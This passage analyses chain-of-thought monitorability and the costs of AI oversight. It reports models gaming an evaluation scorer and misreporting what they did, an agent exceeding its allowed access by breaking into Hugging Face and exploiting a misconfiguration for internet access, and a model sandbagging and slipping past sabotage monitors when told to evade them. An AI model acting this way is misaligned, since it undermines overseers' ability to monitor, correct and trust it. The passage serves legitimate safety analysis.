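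Ought's 2023 forecast that outcome-based training would overtake process supervision looks about half right. Rewarding results has become a major source of new capability where a program can check answers, and separate rewards for each step have not become standard. But developers still usually start by training models on copied reasoning traces, and they can now afford to judge the process too, because language models can do it. Ought had made an exception for process supervision with scalable infrastructure, and model judges are one kind. However, they don't require the short, separately understandable steps that Ought wanted people to supervise, so process supervision has survived without the feature that attracted people who care about interpretability.

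### Keeping graders away from the trace

OpenAI advises developers not to reward good reasoning or penalise bad reasoning in a model's trace, though this is an obvious step once a model judge can read traces cheaply. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

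The rule is meant to keep the trace useful for monitoring. If a grader penalises a plan to cheat that appears in the trace, training may remove the plan from the trace without stopping the cheating. Under the same guidelines, developers should adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test environment. A grader that follows both rules has to detect cheating from the policy's actions and output.

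OpenAI's rule complicates the use of process feedback in RRM. Leike and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might not understand a policy well enough to give such feedback, while OpenAI is concerned that the feedback itself could make the policy harder to understand. A developer can still judge a policy's actions, such as its searches and the commands it runs, while leaving its written reasoning out of the reward. Fan and colleagues had their judge score the reasoning as well. Their tests of final answers cannot show whether this made the reasoning less honest.

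The rule is also easy to break by accident. In some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, graders read the reasoning traces, which OpenAI had not intended. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this did not damage monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discussed the review with OpenAI staff but is separate from OpenAI, so its agreement gives the analysis some additional support.

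Even so, traces have become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model since September 2026, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

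OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. If the flags depended partly on reading traces, though, a model that reveals less in its traces would receive fewer flags even if it behaved the same way. Astra also did better than Sol on other OpenAI alignment tests. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading traces.

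Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave a partial explanation. The researchers studied how much models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Models that predicted text better before any further training could do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could both increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call the two measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models' written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

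The finding about model-generated data matters for imitation because copying another model's reasoning traces is the cheap way to do it. A developer who trains on such traces instead of rewards may still have the same problem. Traces written by human experts might avoid it, but they cost far more, and models trained on them have so far performed poorly.

Cost bears more directly on the choice of architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more work before writing anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since competitors might extend the technique until nobody could read the models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist,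 Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard, arguing that others might go further even if OpenAI did not.

Kokotajlo's argument is the 2018 concern about competitiveness applied to readable reasoning. A company that gives up a more efficient design loses that efficiency, while the benefit depends partly on whether its competitors do the same. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already called the readability of traces fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI says that preserving this readability remains a core goal of its research. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

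### Pauses and withheld models

Oversight costs money, but so do failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while being tested on their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

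OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on work that involved executing code or using tools with possible internet access, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

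Some of the cost is permanent. OpenAI now runs detectors on a model's internal activity at every token. When they flag a suspicious case, automated investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it monitors. By comparison, DeepSeek's proof-writing system analysed each candidate proof 64 times when solving its hardest problems. Careful evaluation of results can therefore require far more computation than monitoring for misbehaviour, and an RRM developer might need both.

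A second halt followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. Singh reports for Reuters in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that training resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards, and that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

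OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It did so because the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model with more reinforcement learning, so it has not lost the whole investment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its new safety requirements slow the release of models.

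These events are evidence that a developer can lose weeks of work to a failure connected with an evaluation score. The 2018 comparison judged competitiveness mainly by what a method costs and achieves, but a method that reaches high capability quickly may lose some of its lead to interruptions and extra monitoring. It is unclear how much. OpenAI supplied most of this information about itself, and it gave durations and one percentage but no financial figures. The company also attributes the August slowdown to two causes, the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The second would have called for stronger security even without the attack.

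The events also don't show that imitating expert reasoning would have avoided the failures. No equally capable model trained to copy experts took the same test for comparison. The agents were also undergoing an evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face, so their focus on the scorer is at most indirect evidence about the rewards they received in training. A model that copied traces from such agents might have picked up the same focus. One that copied only human experts might have been less capable of the attack, but also of the work OpenAI wanted to sell. If it had been as skilled at hacking, OpenAI would probably have had to isolate and monitor it in much the same way.
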